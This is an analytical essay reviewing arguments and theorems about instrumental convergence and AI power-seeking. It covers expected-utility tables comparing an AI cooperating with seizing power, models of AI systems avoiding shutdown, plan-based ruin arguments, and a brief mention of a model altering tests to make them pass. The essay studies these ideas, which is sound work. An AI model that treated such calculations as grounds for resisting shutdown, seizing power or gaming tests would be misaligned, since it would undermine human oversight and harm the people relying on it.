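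Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give all living people tumours if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused, saying its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, since developers train chatbots to give such answers. A system can also correctly describe an action as wrong and still do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably have explained why a programmer shouldn't alter tests to make them pass, but it sometimes did so itself. Still, Thorstad is right that none of these examples shows a system willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

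### What it means to promote a goal

Even Goal Realization is less secure than it looks. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* starts from the widely accepted idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. Bostrom's argument then needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. To judge that premise, we need to know what "promotes" means.

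The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. One suggestion is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does anything else, such as sending an email to ask about it. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but on this definition it can't promote his goal, because it can't make success more likely than itself.

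Another suggestion is to compare the chance of success just after the act with the chance just before it. Suppose Artie wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, which gives him a 95% chance of tenure, and a 10% chance that he will publish now and then, which gives him a 75% chance. There is also a 2% chance that he will publish nothing, in which case his chance of tenure is only 0.1%. His overall chance at the start is:

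0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

If he decides to publish now and then, his chance falls from 91% to 75%. So this definition implies that publishing now and then works against his goal, although it is far better for his career than publishing nothing.

Sharadin avoids both problems by always naming the alternative. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if success is more likely given X than given Y. For example, publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

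Some alarming claims are harmless because they compare only two options. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but we needn't avoid him unless we expect those to be his only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI system will rarely have to choose between just those two.

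Sharadin points out that many goals give an agent no reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and a person who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming very rich. It would be more worrying if almost every agent had a reason to acquire extreme resources.

On a rival account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain it counts promotes the goal. Acquiring a power station doesn't, because the goal is only about counted sand. A defender could say that the power station makes a complete count more likely, but that defines promotion in terms of probability again.

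Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most goals are like this. Even for an open-ended goal, acquiring extreme resources is usually harder than acquiring moderate ones, and failure can be much worse.

The gum example slightly understates the value of extra resources. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips wanted more resources to check its work, and a gum buyer with a million dollars could similarly pay someone to stand by with a spare stick. But this would make the buyer only very slightly more likely to get the gum, and earning the money first would delay the purchase. The share of all possible goals that are open-ended may also matter less than Sharadin suggests, because developers choose which goals to aim for, and "make as much money as possible" is an obvious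 choice. Sharadin's argument is most effective against claims to predict dangerous behaviour without assuming anything about goals.

### Carlsmith's conditions

In a more recent essay, Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He sets out what has to be true of an AI system before we should expect it to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

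- **Agency:** the system can make plans, compare them and carry them out, and its behaviour in the case at hand results from such planning. It sticks to a plan for long enough to complete it, and the plans it considers include ones for gaining power.
- **Motivation:** the system cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. If it has to finish a coding task in the next 10 minutes, it may not have time to break into other computers.
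- **Incentives:** given everything the system cares about and all its options, seeking power is its best choice.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, and that commercial demand will lead companies to build more systems that do. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short, though some take years, such as helping a company grow over the next five years. He finds it much less clear whether the incentives will favour seeking power, even for a superintelligent system.

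Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. He says her decision depends on how happy she is with her job and salary (satisfaction), how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend the rest of her life on the run (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught (failure aversion). Each factor gives people a way to prevent the theft, and societies usually rely on several at once, by making crimes difficult as well as by teaching children that they are wrong.

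### Cooperating or seizing power

Suppose an AI system values continued cooperation with people at 60 and successfully seizing power at 100. If the attempt succeeds with probability q and failure has a value of F, then:

EU(seize power) = q × 100 + (1 − q) × F

The system should make the attempt if this is more than 60.

| If the attempt fails | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | 99% chance | Chance needed to beat cooperating |
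|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct the system and keep using it (F = 50) | 75 | 95 | 99.5 | More than 20% |
| People shut it down (F = 0) | 50 | 90 | 99 | More than 60% |
| People shut it down and destroy everything it has achieved (F = −900) | −400 | 0 | 90 | More than 96% |

Power would be equally useful to all three systems, but the last one should still cooperate at a 90% chance of success. If seizing power also required deception, and the system disliked deceiving people enough to lower the value of success from 100 to 50, it should cooperate in all three cases, even if it were certain to succeed.

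A very small risk of failure can deter a system with a modest goal. Suppose Bostrom's paperclip maker is 99.9% sure that it has made its 32 paperclips. It could take over the world to check again and become 99.999% sure, but if it failed, people would destroy the paperclips. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were less than about one in 1,000.

Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature avoids these calculations because it focuses on a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Failure is so unlikely for such a system that its badness hardly matters. If the system dislikes deception or killing, it can probably find a route that avoids them. A slight preference for having power is then enough to justify seizing it. In the example above, a system that was certain to succeed should seize power even if success were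 worth only 61.

Tarsney similarly concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He thinks it may predict little about other agents, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system will be able to take over easily if AI improves extremely fast. But that system would appear in a world with many other AI systems only somewhat weaker than it, and people could use those systems to improve security and watch for trouble.

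A recent formal model shows how much can depend on the assumption of easy success. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a system that earns a reward of 1 at every step until people shut it down. The chance of a shutdown at each step is d, and γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the system values the next step's reward compared with this one's. The system can also pay a one-time cost k to remove the danger of shutdown for ever. The two options are worth:

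V(cooperate) = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

V(seize power) = γ / (1 − γ) − k

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of a shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing power is worth 99 − k. The system should seize power unless the cost k is more than about 49. But Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and failure means immediate shutdown, seizing power is worth 99q − k. Even if k is zero, seizing power is then better than cooperating only if q is above about 51%. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.1% per step, cooperating is worth about 91, and q has to be above 92%.

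Saklakov also models an aligned system as one for which seizing power carries an enormous penalty, so the result that aligned systems won't seize power is true by definition.

A system's attitude to risk can matter as much as its chance of success. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, considers a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it always values twice the resources twice as much, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate.

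Now suppose each extra dollar is worth less to the AI than the one before, and its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Its utility cannot exceed 1, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth about 0.5. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once the payment reaches about $394.

Developers would have to train a system to have such preferences, and Forethought is only cautiously optimistic that they can. The method also fails if the system considers a successful takeover more likely than payment.

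### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Another argument tries to avoid assumptions about what an AI system wants by considering the plans that would achieve a very hard goal. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks us to imagine picking a plan at random from all writable plans, with odds that depend on each plan's length. We know only that the plan would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as running a fast emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the actions needed to reach the goal, whatever kind of mind chooses them.

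Alex Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorem, replies that Bensinger's claim about what most successful plans involve is different from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals give an agent reason to do. Turner argues that both claims need an assumption about how the AI chooses. Picking plans at random, with odds that depend on their length, is itself a rule for choosing, and an AI that hates lying would choose different plans from one that hates people.

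Suppose the plan most likely to succeed has a 90% chance but is dangerous, and the best safe plan has an 80% chance. The difference of 10 percentage points is the alignment tax, the loss in success or efficiency from choosing a safe plan over the most effective one. Turner accepts that the world determines how large this tax is. But whether a system accepts the loss depends on how it chooses plans. A system that considers only the chance of success will choose the dangerous plan, while one that rejects dangerous plans will choose the safe one and fail more often.

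At one extreme, the task is to torture everyone for ever, so no safe plan exists and the danger is in the task itself. At the other, safe plans work as well as dangerous ones and are easy to find, so any danger comes from how the system chooses. Turner also leaves open the weaker claim that training a system very hard for success will tend to produce one that chooses dangerous plans.

A commenter on Turner's essay defended Bensinger's reasoning with an example from physics. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, closing the door won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good first explanation is that almost none of the possible arrangements of particles are that uneven. The explanation is still good even though you could, in principle, track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. The commenter claimed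 only that Turner hadn't shown that AI plans are unlike gas particles, not that the two are alike. Turner replied that it was still wrong to blame the set of plans itself rather than the way we pick from it.

Turner is right that choosing a plan always involves some rule, but the rule has to be better when a larger proportion of plans are dangerous. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful plans are dangerous. A system rejects 99% of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones, then picks at random from the rest. About 10 dangerous plans and one safe plan remain, so it will choose a dangerous plan about 91% of the time. If it misses only one dangerous plan in 10,000, that falls to about 9%.

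The gas example works because someone closing a door in the ordinary way doesn't respond to where the particles are. Developers do respond to what their systems do, by training them to avoid some kinds of plan. Language models also learn from human writing, in which people usually pursue difficult projects without killing everyone, so their plans are unlikely to resemble a random sample of possible plans. But developers can penalise only the dangerous plans they recognise, and they may not recognise many of them when the task is one that no human has managed.

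## Theorems about most reward functions

Predicting danger by imagining a plan picked at random assumes that most successful plans are dangerous. The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern most goals rather than most plans. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in many simple environments, most reward functions an agent could have make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

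### States, rewards and discounting

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has four parts:

- **States** are complete descriptions of the situation at one moment. There are finitely many of them.
- **Actions** move the agent from one state to the next, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities.
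- **A policy** is a rule that gives an action for every state.
- **A reward function** gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. It plays the role of a goal.

As in Saklakov's model, the discount factor γ measures the agent's patience, so a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as the same reward now. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a larger discounted total.

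### The formula for power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward an optimal policy earns from s onwards under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like a reward per step, since the totals would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 2 at every step from the next one onwards, its discounted total after subtracting R(s) is 18, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 2.

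In a simple example, a machine starts in an entrance hall with two buttons. One shuts it down permanently. The other opens a corridor to a library and a workshop, and the machine must stay forever in whichever room it enters. We give the hall and the corridor a reward of 0, and assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2, one each, to shutdown, the library and the workshop. There are six ways to do this.

| Shutdown | Library | Workshop | Best choice for a patient machine |
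|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay on |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Stay on |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six assignments. From the corridor, the machine can choose the better of two rooms, which is worth 2 in four assignments and 1 in the other two. If the six are equally likely, the corridor's power is 10/6, or about 1.67. The power of the shutdown state is 1, the average of the three rewards. If each reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the corridor's power is 2/3 and the shutdown state's is 1/2.

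The machine has to be patient because shutdown is one step away and the rooms are two steps away. If γ is 0.4, the machine prefers a reward of 1 from shutdown to waiting a step longer for a reward of 2, so it would stay on in only two of the six assignments.

### The two theorems and what "most" counts

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many rearrangements make the claim true as make it false. Each rearrangement counts equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

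The first theorem is that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. One state has at least as many options as another if, after we swap the labels of some states, it offers a copy of everything the agent could do from the other.

The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, each reachable only through its own action. If the first part contains a copy of the second, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second action.

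The proofs work by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown the machine's best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the library makes the library best. The swap turns different assignments into different assignments, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the workshop gives a second set of assignments that favour staying on, which is why the count is four to two.

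The second theorem doesn't cover the machine, because a copy must also match in timing and the machine's rooms take longer to reach than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximize only their long-run average reward, so delays don't matter. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states. In Pac-Man, it is therefore best under most reward functions to avoid immediate death, even though few of these functions resemble the game's usual score.

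The same result applies to any single state in which an agent could stay for ever. For example, a robot that could stop anywhere in a room tends not to stay in the exact centre for ever. The robot can still pass through the centre, but an agent can't leave shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown entirely if it is to end up elsewhere.

It is not true by definition that an optimal agent seeks power in this sense. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is the better choice with probability 2/3. This can happen if going north leads to the first of three rooms in a row and going north-east leads straight to the second. The agent can stay in any room or move on to the next, but can't go back. Going north leaves more rooms available, but the agent takes longer to reach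 the best room unless that room is the first.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while an argument for catastrophe depends on agents trying to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try in the first place.

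Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. They also write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. Thorstad adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

The objection is right about what the theorems cover. But resistance to shutdown would matter even in a system with no plan to take over, because people rely on being able to switch off systems that make mistakes.

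*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and adds up how much an agent values the state of each. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, and can take resources from it without any lasting loss. If those resources let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

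The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. It will take resources from the region as long as it values the region's best state less than 30 above its worst.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their model comes much closer to disempowerment than the shutdown results do, and it doesn't depend on counting goals. But its conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions that the agent cares very little about people and can take what it wants using few resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that such a premise about how an agent trades off its values might support a prediction of catastrophe, but that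 the argument would then not rely on instrumental convergence.

### Dreamland

In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The second theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, it is optimal to enter Dreamland rather than stay out. Every state in Dreamland could be harmless, with the agent counting a different number of sheep in each.

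If we likewise replace the hall machine's shutdown state with eight dream states, it can end up in 10 places. A dream state has the highest reward in 80% of the ways to assign 10 different rewards to those places, so a patient machine would usually choose a dream state.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two possible replies, and that both weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland to every system. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on counting them.

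The second reply is better. Defenders can add that companies want systems that produce results in the world, such as working software or new medicines. For such goals, all of Dreamland is a single outcome in which nothing gets done, while staying on makes many different outcomes possible. But this assumes AI systems will have such goals, and these goals can also make different states outside Dreamland equivalent. If a system only wants you to have your milk, every state in which the milk has arrived is equally good, including those in which someone then switches the system off.

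Describing states in more detail can eliminate the majority. Suppose each state includes a record of every button the machine has chosen, and the record continues after shutdown, when the buttons no longer do anything. After 10 more choices between two buttons, there are 1,024 possible records, whether the machine is on or off. A reward function can favour any of them, just as a suitable utility function can make Shah's twitching agent a maximiser. Shutdown then leads to as many final states as staying on does.

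So the result depends on which differences between states an agent could care about. Tarsney similarly thinks theorems that assume a lot about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom defined it.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and the formula for power can give strange results for agents with limited knowledge. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by the formula you are able to win, even though you don't know which ticket that is. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy an agent knows.

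*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as we can redirect their decisions by changing settings such as rewards, utilities or other numbers. Suppose that whenever the settings lead to outcome A, we can rearrange them in n ways that lead to an outcome in set B. If all the resulting settings are different, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

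They illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can walk into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a Pac-Man who maximises utility survives in four of them, just like the machine. He could instead be given a number from 1 to 6 and walk into the ghost only if it is 1. He would then survive for five of the six numbers without maximising anything. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who walks into the ghost whatever utilities or number he is given.

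Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. An older learning algorithm can't train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm might train an agent to stay for a key, but train one to leave for a sword if we swap the rewards for the two items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward settings.

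This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the original theorems only because real systems aren't optimal. It also makes it easier to see that the result depends on what we rearrange. Suppose four of the player's five possible first moves lead to death. If the settings are rewards for the moves themselves, and the player makes the move with the highest reward, the player dies under four out of five rearrangements. If the settings are rewards for what happens later, most rearrangements favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of agent as less worrying but also less useful.

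Developers want training methods that they can direct towards many different outcomes. But being able to redirect a system also helps them steer it away from power-seeking, if they can find the right settings and tell whether those settings worked.

### Which rewards training produces

Thorstad's strongest objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent shuts itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. The number of rearrangements that lead to avoiding shutdown matters only if the agent could easily have had one of the other sets of values.

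Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Suppose we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can then be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, 18 of which make some crime the best choice. Adding crimes greatly increases the number of assignments that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that he doesn't obey the law by luck, and that a superintelligent system with even imperfect moral learning need not depend on luck to do so either.

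For example, suppose training gives the machine in the hall each of the two assignments that favour shutdown with probability 45%, and each of the other four with probability 2.5%. Staying on is still best in four of the six assignments, but the chance that the machine gets one of those four is only 10%. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

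Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give the most direct reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, because they count only goals that fit an agent's training. They use the example of CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit everything the agent did in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead.

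Suppose a trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards of states it has never visited doesn't affect which actions were best in training, so all these rearrangements fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, at least n times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown.

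In the model, an agent's good behaviour in training may not determine how it responds to a new shutdown request. To turn the count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any goal that fits. They also assume that no state from training is reachable from the new situation and that no reward is negative. If rewards can be negative, the result can reverse. For example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step until it shuts down should shut down immediately.

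The assumption of equal probability is the least plausible. It implies that what the agent learned has no bearing on how it values anything new. On that assumption, we couldn't predict where the CoinRun agent would go in a level with new states, but it went to the end, as it had in training. It generalised systematically, though in a way its developers didn't want. An agent that has accepted shutdown in thousands of different situations might also accept it in a new one, or it might have learned a goal that merely happened to fit those situations. Researchers have to study how training generalises to find out which is more likely.

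### What the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues show that avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for an agent with no survival instinct. This answers critics who think worries about power-seeking come only from treating machines as if they were human. They prove that in environments with the right structure, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. Turner and Tadepalli extend this kind of result to many agents that aren't optimal, and Krakovna and Kramar extend it to goals that fit an agent's training.

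These are claims about numbers of reward functions or settings. They become claims about probability only if we add an assumption about how likely each reward function or setting is, and none of the theorems includes that assumption. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad concludes that, without assumptions about designers, we learn at most that they should use some judgment. That lesson is modest, but it is a reason not to choose a system's goals carelessly. If an agent could end up in 100 places, including shutdown, and 100 different rewards are assigned to them at random, shutdown has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest reward. A designer with full control over the rewards could make shutdown the best every time by changing a single number. Developers of current AI systems have much less control, because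 they choose the rewards used in training but can't directly set what the system learns to value.

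## What follows when an agent's desires are unknown

Developers can't directly set what a system learns to value, so it matters what we could predict about a rational agent without knowing anything about its desires. Turner and colleagues studied this by counting reward functions in one kind of model. Gallow and Tarsney use expected utility theory to cover a much wider range of decisions, and reach different results. Gallow finds three weak tendencies and denies that seeking survival or resources is among them. Tarsney finds that nearly every agent is drawn to certain kinds of power, but that many real choices don't involve those kinds.

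### Desires drawn at random

Gallow represents desires with a function that gives a number to each way the world could turn out, which he calls a world. The better a world satisfies the agent, the higher its number. If intelligence doesn't favour any desires and nobody has designed them, he suggests treating them as a random draw from all such functions. He assumes that:

- every world satisfies the agent equally well on average;
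- a world is as likely to be better than this average by a given amount as to be worse by the same amount (symmetry);
- learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others (independence).

An act counts as a convergent means if an agent choosing among n acts has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. This is a low standard, since an 11% chance is enough when there are 10 acts.

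Even so, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to any other act B as the reverse, even if A is overthrowing a government and B is gardening. Symmetry and independence together make each set of desires as likely as its reversal, and reversing the desires reverses the preference. Suppose the average is 0, A leads to a world worth 7 and B to a world worth 3. An agent with the opposite desires values these worlds at −7 and −3, so it prefers B. Reversing all the values also reverses every expected utility, so the same reasoning covers acts with uncertain results.

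With three or more acts, an agent can be more likely to choose some than others. An act that is certain to lead to one world has the value of that world, which may be very high or very low, while an act that could lead to many worlds has their average value, which is usually closer to the middle. The best and worst of several acts tend to have extreme values, so acts that leave less to chance are more often the best, and therefore chosen, but also more often the worst.

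Gallow proves this by also assuming that the value of each world follows the same bell curve. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. If an agent has one certain act and two coin tosses, and no two acts can lead to the same world, it picks the certain act 36.6% of the time and each coin toss 31.7% of the time. No act can have more than a 50% chance of being picked, because it must beat every rival and has only even odds against each.

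The chance that an act is the best of n also has a lower limit. The act must have a higher expected utility than each of the n − 1 alternatives. If these comparisons were independent, its chance of coming out ahead in all of them would be 1/2^(n−1). But an act that beats one alternative probably has a high expected utility, which makes it more likely to beat the others, so its chance is at least that high. The minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

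This limit holds only if different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow thinks real decisions are like this, because a full description of a world includes what the agent did. If different acts could lead to the same world, some acts might never be the single best choice. For example, an agent that could bring about any world it liked with certainty would have no reason to prefer a gamble among them.

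We can learn very little about danger from the lower limit, because it depends so heavily on how we count the options. If disempowering humanity is one of four acts, the agent has at least a one in eight chance of choosing it. That minimum falls to one in 524,288 if we divide the same options into 20 acts.

### Keeping choices and keeping desires

Suppose someone offers an agent a different prize on each of 10 days, and the offers end once it takes one. If its desires are random and concern only which prize it gets, each prize has a 10% chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will wait on the first day. More generally, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, both in agents that commit to a whole plan at the start and in agents that choose each step by predicting what they will want to do afterwards.

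He finds a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one world, in which it gets a with new desires, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two worlds. If we draw the values of these three worlds independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three, even though it may care about the change itself.

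One exception would be an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press only the right button, and pressing that one restores the original desire, so the agent can't act on its desire without changing it.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most 10 rounds, the agent has 11 possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably risk its life in the first round.

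He doesn't find a bias towards resources, better technology or greater intelligence either. An agent may not know what it will do once it is more intelligent, so the preference for leaving less to chance may even count against making itself more intelligent. Killing everyone wouldn't clearly give it more choices, since other people tend to force an agent to make choices. And a bias towards an act can be real without making the act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

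### Long plans

A critic objected, in an online discussion of Gallow's draft, that even odds between two acts mean much less if each act is a long plan. Suppose one plan consists of a million small changes to the world, and another consists of improving technology once and then making 999,999 larger changes. By Gallow's theorem, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. But even if any two plans have even odds, the best of *all* plans could nearly always begin with improving technology.

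Earlier in the discussion, Gallow had said that two biases have opposite effects when an agent could begin by gaining power. More plans may begin this way, but they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The critic pointed out that neither bias need apply to the example, because we could make everything predictable and give the agent the same number of actions with either technology. The larger changes would still have an obvious advantage, though this would depend somewhat on how we distribute the agent's desires.

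What follows depends a great deal on the assumptions made about the agent's desires. Imagine an agent with a cart at position 0 on a long track and 10 moves. In each move, the cart can stay still or go one place left or right. The agent can also spend the first move fitting an engine, after which the cart goes 10 places at a time. Without the engine, the cart can end up in any of 21 places, from −10 to 10. With it, the cart can end up in 19, the multiples of 10 from −90 to 90. If the agent's value for each place is independent of its value for every other place, as Gallow assumes, the engine doesn't help.

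Now suppose the agent wants to get as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any of the 181 places from −90 to 90. The agent can get closer to 150 of them with the engine, and closer to only 18 without it. So the critic is right about agents that value similar outcomes similarly. Most goals we can describe are of this kind, since someone who wants a million dollars will be almost as happy with $999,999. Independence excludes these goals, and so leaves out much of the reason technology is useful.

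### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney compares the positions an agent could be in, rather than particular plans. In any position, the agent's strategies give it a set of lotteries to choose from. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The agent is more powerful in a position that offers a wider range of lotteries. A position's value to the agent is the expected utility of the best lottery available there.

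He assumes less about random desires than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves a utility function's probability unchanged, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that high and low utilities are equally common.

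He then defines four ways one position can be more powerful than another, and works out how a random agent would choose between the two.

| Power relation | What is true of the more powerful position | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | More likely than the other |
| Interiority | It offers all the other position's lotteries, with room to spare around them in every direction | Almost certain |
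| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we swap the labels of some outcomes | At least as likely as the other |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we swap the labels of some outcomes | More likely than the other |

Under interiority, every agent that prefers some outcome to another strictly prefers the stronger position. Suppose the best lottery in the weaker position gives A, B and C the probabilities above, and their utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Its expected utility is 0.65. In the stronger position, the agent can move a little probability from C to A. If it can move one percentage point, its expected utility rises to 0.66. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can improve its best lottery in the same way, because interiority ensures that the lottery gives each outcome some probability and that the agent can shift a little of it to any other outcome.

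Another of Tarsney's examples shows that swapping labels weakens the result. An agent can go up and get A with probability 1/2 and B with 1/3, or go down and choose between two lotteries. The first gives A 1/3 and B 1/2, and the second gives A 1/6 and B 2/3. C has probability 1/6 in every case. The first lower lottery is the upper one with A and B swapped, and the second is an extra option. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the odds are even. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

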